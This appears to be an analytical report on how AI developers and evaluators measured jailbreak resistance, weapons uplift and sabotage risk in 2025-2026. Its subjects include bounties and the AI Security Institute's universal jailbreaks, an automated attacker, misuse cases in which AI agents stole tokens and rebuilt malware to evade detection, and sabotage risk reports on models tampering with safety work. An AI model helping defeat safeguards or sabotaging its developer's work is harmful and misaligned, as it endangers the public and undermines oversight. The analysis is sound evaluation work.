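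The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, which is weaker than the bound of one from the original bounty. But the newer evidence is more useful for a risk assessment because it comes from a system that was practical to use.

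The size of the safeguard's improvement is harder to determine. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per query as in the previous generation, but that figure is based on one discovery in 198,000 queries. If nothing had improved, that many queries would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through. The paper makes a reasonable case for improvement, but its numbers don't support a precise ranking.

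Participants in the third system's bounty had made 569,000 queries without finding a method that answered all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. An assessment based only on the bounty would have contained accurate numbers but been wrong about whether such jailbreaks existed.

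### Time to a jailbreak at the AI Security Institute

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that they had found one in every system tested, but that the time needed had risen sharply for some systems. In biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes for the first and over 7 hours for the second. They exploited a publicly known weakness in the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

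The 40-fold increase is real progress, which the institute credits to companies' extra layers of protection and faster repairs. But it compares two systems, and others improved less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The 5-hour figure wouldn't support a developer's claims about protection against cyberattacks. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that a new model will resist attacks at least as well as its predecessor.

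The times are for experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI also cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. The measurements are therefore most useful for comparing safeguards. Using them to assess the level of danger also requires the estimates about attackers that Clymer and colleagues proposed.

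AISI's more recent published times concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biological series. In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and there was no equivalent figure for the final version.

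Penligent, a security company, reports on its blog that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones. Patching these attacks therefore gave OpenAI little reason to expect the next one to take much longer to find.

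In September 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how well a model's resistance to jailbreaks carries over to new attackers. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed known jailbreaks and also used automated attackers that had played no part in training the model. In one test, the model passed only if it resisted every attack within a given number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only about a 5% chance of resisting 300 in a row. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models, but it tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections in the released product.

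### An automated system against the bounty

By then, Anthropic was also building an automated attacker. In February 2026 it had set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, records that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It reached the goal on 6 October 2026.

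Anthropic announced the result on 19 October in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It had compared the automated system with bounties that it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired eight questions with three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial in aggregate than those of the bounties, which was the test it had set in February.

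This is a striking result, but Anthropic designed, ran and judged the comparison. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises a more detailed blog post but gives no date. The short announcement omits how Anthropic scored the submissions, how much computing power the system used, and whether the system had information about the classifiers that an outsider would lack. Anthropic also compares results question by question and doesn't say whether the system found a single method that worked on all eight questions. Because the same system attacked the same eight questions in three related versions of the safeguard, the 24 pairs aren't 24 separate experiments.

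The comparison may understate what the human participants could do. In the 2025 demonstration, people stopped improving an answer once it passed. If participants in 2026 did the same, an automated system that kept improving its answers could beat their best submissions without being better at finding a way in. The promised post could settle this by reporting how long each side took to reach the same score.

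If the result holds up, it weakens earlier evidence from bounties in two ways. First, it means the best submissions to Anthropic's bounty between April and September were not the best attacks available, so the bounty made the classifiers look stronger than they were. Earlier bounties probably had the same fault, as the experts with automated tools had already shown for one system. Second, it changes how much an attacker can achieve in an hour. The original bounty lasted about two months. If an attacker had a system that could match that effort in two days, the bounty's clean record would give a developer almost no evidence that the classifiers would withstand a third day of attack.

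How much this matters depends on who has an automated attacker. The old evidence may still apply to a novice working alone with ordinary tools, the main kind of attacker addressed in the ASL-3 report, but it is a poor guide to a well-funded group that can build its own automated attacker. Developers are not the only ones automating attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If tools like this become easy to obtain, novices will have them too.

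Automation also helps developers keep their evidence current. Anthropic's bounties covered three generations of classifiers in less than five months, so each generation lasted about seven weeks on average. A two-month bounty may end after the company has replaced the system being tested. A two-day automated test can be finished before each new version is released, and Anthropic could repeat it whenever outsiders develop a better method. People would still need to look for methods that the automated system cannot find.

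Anthropic does not promise that its safeguards will hold for any particular length of time. In its roadmap, the company commits to protections at least as rigorous as its current ones, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers keep adapting.

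## 2025 to 2026: how new evidence changed the threat models

Researchers need a threat model to judge whether a model's forbidden answers would help anyone make a weapon or break into a network, because red-team results don't show this. In 2025, researchers used a real laboratory to test a common assumption about biological weapons. Anthropic's investigations of its own users then undermined assumptions about who can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The company also rewrote its thresholds for weapons, in one case three months after reporting that its models didn't meet the old version.

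### Finding the step that stops attackers

A developer can revise a threat model in four stages:

1. Break the path into steps.
2. Find the limiting step, where most attackers currently fail.
3. Test whether the AI model gets people past that step.
4. Change the threat model to fit the result. This may mean changing which step counts as the main obstacle, which attackers to worry about, or which harms to cover.

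In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this approach to one scenario, in which one to five people without backing from a state or terrorist organisation engineer a virus that causes an epidemic. He identified three hard steps: finding a virus that would spread, getting the materials and working for months without being caught, and doing the laboratory work. For each, he described an AI capability that would make the step much easier. The threshold for laboratory work is met if a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

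Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step blocks every attempt. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one obstacle raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can multiply it. A developer that tests only the step it considers hardest could therefore miss the risk from a model that makes every step a little easier.

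Righetti then turned the steps into a model with six quantities: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI passed his thresholds for laboratory work and attack planning, and nobody took further precautions, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

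His central estimates also imply a change in the most likely attacker. The last column of this table compares the product of the first three columns across groups, ignoring attackers who are caught.

| Group | People | Could make a virus, before and after | Would try each year, per million able | Share of capable attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 53% → 9% |
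| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 35% → 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 12% → 21% |

Before the change, a developer would have good reason to focus on a small number of trained biologists. Afterwards, most of the danger would come from science graduates, because there are many more of them. Safeguards that rely on monitoring people with specialist training would miss most of the capable attackers.

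The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance after the change is 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without the change. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and estimated a similar but smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The scenario leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems.

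### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory step was the easiest to test directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), on which Righetti was a senior author, reported a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

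The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and nobody to ask for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

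Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference or slightly hurt people's chances, but it is unlikely to have made success more than 2.62 times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

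The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both groups' rates were far lower.

### What the trial can change

The result weakens the argument that AI models available in mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virus maker in two months. A standard calculation from the counts puts the AI group between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. Righetti's threshold for laboratory work is a gain of 10 points, so the trial gives no sign that those models had reached it, at least when used by ordinary novices.

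A developer could also put the estimate into Righetti's model. If AI multiplied the share of people able to make a virus by 1.42 in every group and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%. At the upper end of the interval, it would rise to about 0.39%. Both are well below the 1.0% in his scenario, which also assumes that AI helps with planning and that more people try.

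This calculation is rough because an attacker has to complete several tasks, and an advantage of 1.42 on each of three tasks could multiply to about 2.9. But Hong and colleagues found no sign of such growth. Their model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial's results also differed from expectations about which steps are hard. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expected. The AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly, and the novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes.

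In the bioweapon example, the developer had assumed that laboratory skill was what novices lacked most. It should now break laboratory work down into separate skills and test the ones at which people failed. The finding about where people failed will probably remain valid longer than the estimate of uplift, because the internet group's results do not depend on any AI model.

The comparison between the groups goes out of date much faster. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A newer model that gave correct sequences could help most where the older ones failed. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an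 estimate of worst-case risk.

The researchers also simplified some of the tasks, and participants did not have to buy materials, build a laboratory or hide what they were doing. A model that helped with those steps could increase the risk without improving anyone's laboratory work. Because all the participants were novices, the trial cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists.

Written tests may give a different impression of the same models. Anthropic had run planning trials because a model that does well on a quiz may still be of little practical use. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported average scores of 63% for people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards and 25% for people with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Opus 4 was also available in the laboratory trial. The two ratios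 are not directly comparable because a plan's score and a person's chance of success are different measures. But the difference is a reason to check whether better plans lead to better laboratory work before using planning results in a risk estimate.

Anthropic's report lists some of the evidence that could change its threat model, such as findings about how long people need access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the path is. It keeps the ASL-3 report's assumption that a non-expert needs sustained help. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which is consistent with this assumption, but the trial did not test whether fewer would have been enough. If so, a jailbreak that works for only one long session would be more dangerous than Anthropic assumes.

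### Cyberattacks by less skilled attackers

The limiting step can disappear much faster in cyberattacks than in biology, because an AI model can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself, while a novice in biology has to turn the model's advice into careful work by hand.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had AI attack its targets with considerable autonomy. Developers could still assume then that only a state or another well-resourced group could organise such an operation. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, argues that this assumption no longer holds. Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of what attackers need to coordinate AI agents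 through an attack.

The older threat model treated skilled labour as the main obstacle for attackers, who needed people to find a way in, write tools and make sense of unfamiliar systems. Anthropic describes several criminals, apparently affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used AI to overcome that obstacle. In one attack, they started with a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, and took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

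A Russian espionage group used AI agents to speed up a different step, rebuilding malicious software after security products detect it. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and, if so, kept modifying them until they evaded detection. Attackers used to lose time on this rebuilding, so a threat model that still counts each new detection as a long delay would underestimate such a group.

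People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But an attacker's skill had become a poor guide to who they were or how much harm they could do. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that high-risk attackers differed from low-risk ones mainly in how well they orchestrated their AI systems, and no longer in technical skill. It updated its classifiers as a result.

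If a developer updates only the chance of success in its risk estimate, and not the number of attackers and attempts, it could miss most of the increase in risk.

Anthropic chose the most notable cases from the attackers it had caught using its own models, so the report cannot show how common such attacks are. To estimate uplift, it had to judge what each attacker would have done without AI, which nobody observed. Outside confirmation is limited, although Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

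However, a few cases are enough to justify some revisions. If a threat model assumes that only states can run large autonomous attacks, one well-documented attack of this kind by criminals disproves that assumption. Estimating how much the risk has grown would take much more data.

### New harms and expert attackers

The September report also added conventional weapons to Anthropic's threat models as a category of misuse, with six cases linked to China, Russia and Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance systems for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

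In the four cases that involved building weapons systems, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. They used Claude mainly for engineering labour. They split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose, so a test of whether Claude refuses individual dangerous questions would not cover their method. In response, Anthropic developed tests of conventional weapons work and launched classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

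In biology, some of the people Anthropic was worried about were trained scientists. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, researchers got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

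That uncertainty makes these cases weaker evidence than the cyberattacks, where the theft revealed the intent. Scientists routinely apply for grants to study dangerous viruses, and people in a blocked country may hide their location just to use the product. The cases show that the developer has to consider experts as well as novices. But the laboratory trial provides little evidence about experts, because they already have the skills it tested.

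Protecting against experts also interferes more with legitimate research. A classifier aimed at novices can block instructions for making known weapons with little effect on most research, but one aimed at experts may have to restrict advanced biology that is also useful for medicine. Anthropic acknowledged this in February, when its classifiers did not yet cover all the work that might help someone develop a novel weapon. It was unsure whether any way of making that risk very low would do society more good than harm.

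### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic changed its formal thresholds over the same period, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main revisions. Until early 2026, the policy's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Date | Change | Reason in the changelog |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons | To clarify which capabilities need protections beyond ASL-3 |
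| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | The weapons threat involves many people using an unprotected model, more likely through a jailbreak than through theft |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, with weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons | None for the narrower scope |
| May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "To better track the threat model of concern" |

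Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds, but it did explain in its February risk report why it prioritizes biological weapons that could cause a pandemic. One release could do enormous damage, there may be little warning, and AI could help people overcome gaps in knowledge and skill. Chemical weapons rank lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene.

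Similar reasoning might justify leaving out nuclear weapons if the main obstacle is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply. But outsiders cannot judge that argument unless Anthropic makes it. Despite the narrower scope, the company's usage policy still prohibits CBRN misuse, including requests for help with radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the February report.

The reason for the May 2025 change depends on the kind of attacker. A few employees capable of stealing a model add little to the risk if the danger comes from a large number of novices, but a single theft could be enough if it comes from one well-funded team of experts. The current policy partly reflects this difference. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry protect models from theft by much stronger attackers, but Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to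 a wider set of uses.

The May 2026 revision changed what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous. The July edition of the policy lists no later change to this threshold.

| | February 2026 | After the May 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
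| What the model does | "Significantly help" them obtain and deploy a novel weapon | Replace a world-leading specialist, so that the team can design and deploy the weapon |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | Not stated | For example, what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

Some of these changes make the threshold easier to reach. A weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts, whereas the February wording required something far worse. The baseline also stays fixed at 2023. If a developer compared each model with the latest tools, every new model might seem to add only a little, even as the total help available to attackers grew.

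However, the required capability is harder to reach. Suppose a model halves an expert team's research time, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist to design the weapon. That could count as significant help under the February wording, but it would not meet the new threshold because the model has not replaced the specialist.

### Did the threshold move because models were getting close?

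A company that sets its own thresholds may be tempted to redefine them just before a model reaches them. Stelling and colleagues raised a related concern in 2025, when they found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

The timing in this case somewhat supports that suspicion. In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the old threshold, but some results were close enough that the threshold's wording mattered. The model scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. It also passed the upper warning level on three of six computational biology tasks. Expert red-teamers generally agreed that it sped up and broadened their research, which could count as significant help.

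Other results supported Anthropic's judgement. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, which contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule out a dangerous level of ability. The red-teamers also found that the model could not consistently produce new biological ideas and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

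As with weapons, Anthropic redefined a threshold for automating AI research that was hard to apply. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached this threshold. It replaced the threshold in the rewrite later that month, then revised the new definition in April and July.

The case for the new weapons threshold is that the old one described the danger badly. Much faster reading and brainstorming may help an expert team without getting it past the step where it would otherwise fail. The old wording also did not cover a weapon that could kill as many people as COVID-19. In February, Anthropic admitted that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of AI help most likely to matter for novel weapons. The May wording identifies a limiting step, the scarcity of world-leading specialists, which gives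 evaluators a better idea of what to test.

This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it holds only if the specialist is the limiting step. If a team of recent PhDs could succeed without one given enough time, a model that saved them years of work would be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The experts Righetti interviewed similarly warned against relying on any single obstacle, although they were discussing much smaller groups.

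Anthropic gave a reason for the May revision but did not identify the evidence behind it, such as a new study, a red team's finding or advice from specialists. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company changed the threshold because it had learned something about weapons or because its models were getting close to the old one. Anthropic could make this much easier to judge by assessing its next few models under both wordings and publishing the results. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why that model's help to an expert team was not dangerous enough to count.

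## February to May 2026: periodic risk reports and outside review

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite changed both its thresholds and its commitment to pause. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company now commits to delays only in narrower circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. It promises instead to publish regular risk reports that describe the danger from its models and justify carrying on. A worse rating therefore no longer forces a pause by itself, which makes it important that readers can check the reasoning behind the rating.

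### The reporting cycle

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and conduct up to a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. The authors may add later news but don't promise to include all of it. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that the authors could be thorough without rushing to include very recent changes. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, and the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seems like a long time.

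A report has to cover every model that the public can use and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

For each threat, Anthropic describes the threat model, its evidence about what the models can do, and how well its protections work. It then estimates the remaining risk, states whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify the risk.

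Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its protections changed or departed, even temporarily, from what its previous report described, and explain how they affected the risk. It must reconsider any decision it made between reports to start using a new model internally, in light of what it has learned since. These requirements make it harder to quietly drop a claim that turned out to be false, which a company could do if it wrote each assessment from scratch.

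But the schedule allows long delays. If Anthropic learns of a broken safeguard the day after a coverage date, it can publish the report a month later without mentioning the problem, then wait another six months for the next one. By then, readers will have relied on an outdated description for about seven months.

### Who approves a report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

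This is close to AISI's scheme, which has a writer, a red team that attacks the argument, and a decision-maker. But the critics can't block a report, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish their reviews.

The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The requirement makes sense because any company could use this argument to justify almost anything its competitors were already doing. But it depends on the type of argument, not on how serious the findings are. If Anthropic raised a rating from "very low" to "low" without comparing itself to competitors, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the new assessment without the board or the Trust.

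Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the report without redactions. Before July, everyone with ordinary clearance received it, but Anthropic decided some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it may tell the public.

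The policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should next time.

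The rules for a required review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreements and their opinion of the redactions. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise write what they like.

### What triggers an early update

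Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Version 3.3 "refined" these rules in May. Both rules concern new models, and neither mentions a red-team finding or a change in a threat model.

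| Event after a report | Does version 3.4 require an early update? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | Yes |
| Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Yes, within 30 days |
| A red team finds a universal jailbreak in an existing model | No |
| New research shows that the threat model is wrong | No |
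| Someone discovers that a safeguard was not running | No, but the next report must cover it if it is noteworthy |

In the bioweapon example, a red team could disprove the safeguard claim, or a laboratory trial could show that the tests had measured the wrong skill. Neither discovery would require the developer to publish anything before its next scheduled report. Anthropic could still choose to publish early, and it would presumably fix the jailbreak without waiting, but readers could not learn from the fix alone whether the old rating was right.

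One argument for leaving these triggers out is that red teams often find flaws that don't affect the overall rating, and a company that had to reissue its assessment after each one would have less time for careful work. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 when it lengthened its testing interval. But a rule could exclude trivial findings, as the European Code of Practice does by requiring an update only when something has "materially undermined" the developer's justification, although that update goes to the AI Office.

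Anthropic had also made a stricter promise in its May 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards, which was to investigate any meaningful weakening of its argument and correct it within 30 days. Version 3.4 has no equivalent deadline. The risk reports now cover most of what was in the safeguards reports, and it is unclear whether the earlier promise still applies.

### The pilot report

Anthropic had tried this kind of report before the policy required one. In October 2025, it published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, for example by tampering with safety research or hiding weaknesses in important code. The assessment covered the models in use in summer 2025. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented the exercise as practice for possible future obligations and described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

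Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to find flaws in the company's safety arguments, wrote one, and METR (2025) wrote the other. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees.

Giving the outside reviewer the internal review was a good idea, because an employee who has spent weeks attacking the argument can point an outsider to its weakest steps. Sharing the review also makes it harder for a company to ignore its own critics. The current policy keeps the internal criticism but doesn't require Anthropic to publish it.

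METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. A reviewer that relies on the developer's answers can find bad inferences from the evidence but is much less likely to discover that the evidence itself is wrong or incomplete.

The next sabotage report came out on 10 February 2026 and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy at the time required one only after a model had crossed a threshold for automating research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but found that judgement increasingly subjective. To rely less on it, the company had promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

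METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places. METR wrote a second version of the review after receiving a revised draft of the report on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match that draft, and promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion. Outside review had therefore become a way to correct a published assessment, even though the policy does not list it as a trigger.

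One of Anthropic's public goals for 2026 was to thoroughly red-team its case that its models are not misaligned, partly by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic retired the goal in October and acknowledged that it had done less of this red-teaming than it intended.

### The February report on known weapons

Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy covered four threats. It rated the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as "very low", and from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Its most detailed argument about misuse concerned known chemical and biological weapons, a risk it also rated "very low but not negligible".

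Anthropic made separate arguments for its weaker and stronger models. The weaker ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, run with lighter protections, and the company argued that they could not give an attacker significant help. The stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, run behind the classifiers described earlier, and Anthropic argued that an attacker would struggle to get sustained help from them.

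Anthropic based the dividing line partly on the weapon-planning trial described earlier. People with Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high. Both results were below 2.8 times, the level Anthropic had set for requiring stronger protections, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 anyway because, given other evidence, it could not rule out that they were needed.

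Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6 because it saves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for lighter protections, and Opus 4.6 was going to get the stronger ones regardless. This is a sensible way to choose protections, but it leaves a gap in the risk estimate. The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on how much the unprotected model can do, and for the most capable model in the report, the evidence on this came from automated tests and a trial of an older model. Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about what its test results imply for how much a model would help a real attacker over several months.

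The safeguards claim depended mainly on four kinds of evidence:

- A standing bug bounty has had more than 100 active participants a month on average since May 2025. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.
- Outside red-teamers also test the classifiers.
- Contractors search the dark web for public jailbreaks, for markets that sell private ones, and for stolen access keys.
- Anthropic usually runs a dedicated bounty before it makes a significant change to the classifiers.

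Since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for the protected models. Its contractors hadn't found any in private forums either, but the company admitted that they might not have gotten into the right ones. The bounty and the outside red-teamers did find some, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks lowered the quality of the model's answers, sometimes by a lot.

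Anthropic compared this record with its May 2025 forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. On the public evidence, the forecast had been too pessimistic, since the company knew of no such days. It concluded that these jailbreaks were rare.

However, the private jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic promised to work on its repair times and report on them again in its next report. It did not publish the number of jailbreaks it had found or how long each stayed open, though it redacted some of this passage for public safety. In the earlier invented example, the developer could leave a flaw open for 26 days before the expected harm for the year exceeded its limit. Readers of the February report can't make that kind of comparison. The rating is a phrase rather than a number, so it isn't clear how slow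 repairs would have to be before "very low" became "low".

Another weakness of the bounty evidence is that all the participants, however many there are, attack the same eight questions about biology, and Anthropic can train its classifiers on the attempts. After months of this, the classifiers may protect those eight answers better than others that an attacker would want. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer guards against this by keeping its test questions from the engineers who build the safeguards.

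Anthropic had also cut back on a method that might have found jailbreaks in real use. In May 2025, it planned to search past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers, partly to measure how often people were discovering jailbreaks. By February it had "de-emphasized" this because the results weren't useful enough to act on. The decision may have been a fair use of staff time, but it weakens the statement "we are not aware of any."

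Anthropic considered other ways for an attacker to get help. An attacker might find a jailbreak alone, but the company thought this was unlikely to achieve much, because even extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number, many of which exploited overlapping weaknesses. An attacker might buy a jailbreak on the black market, but would risk detection, and the seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it for the bounty. An attacker might also steal the model, which Anthropic thought would be very hard for most groups.

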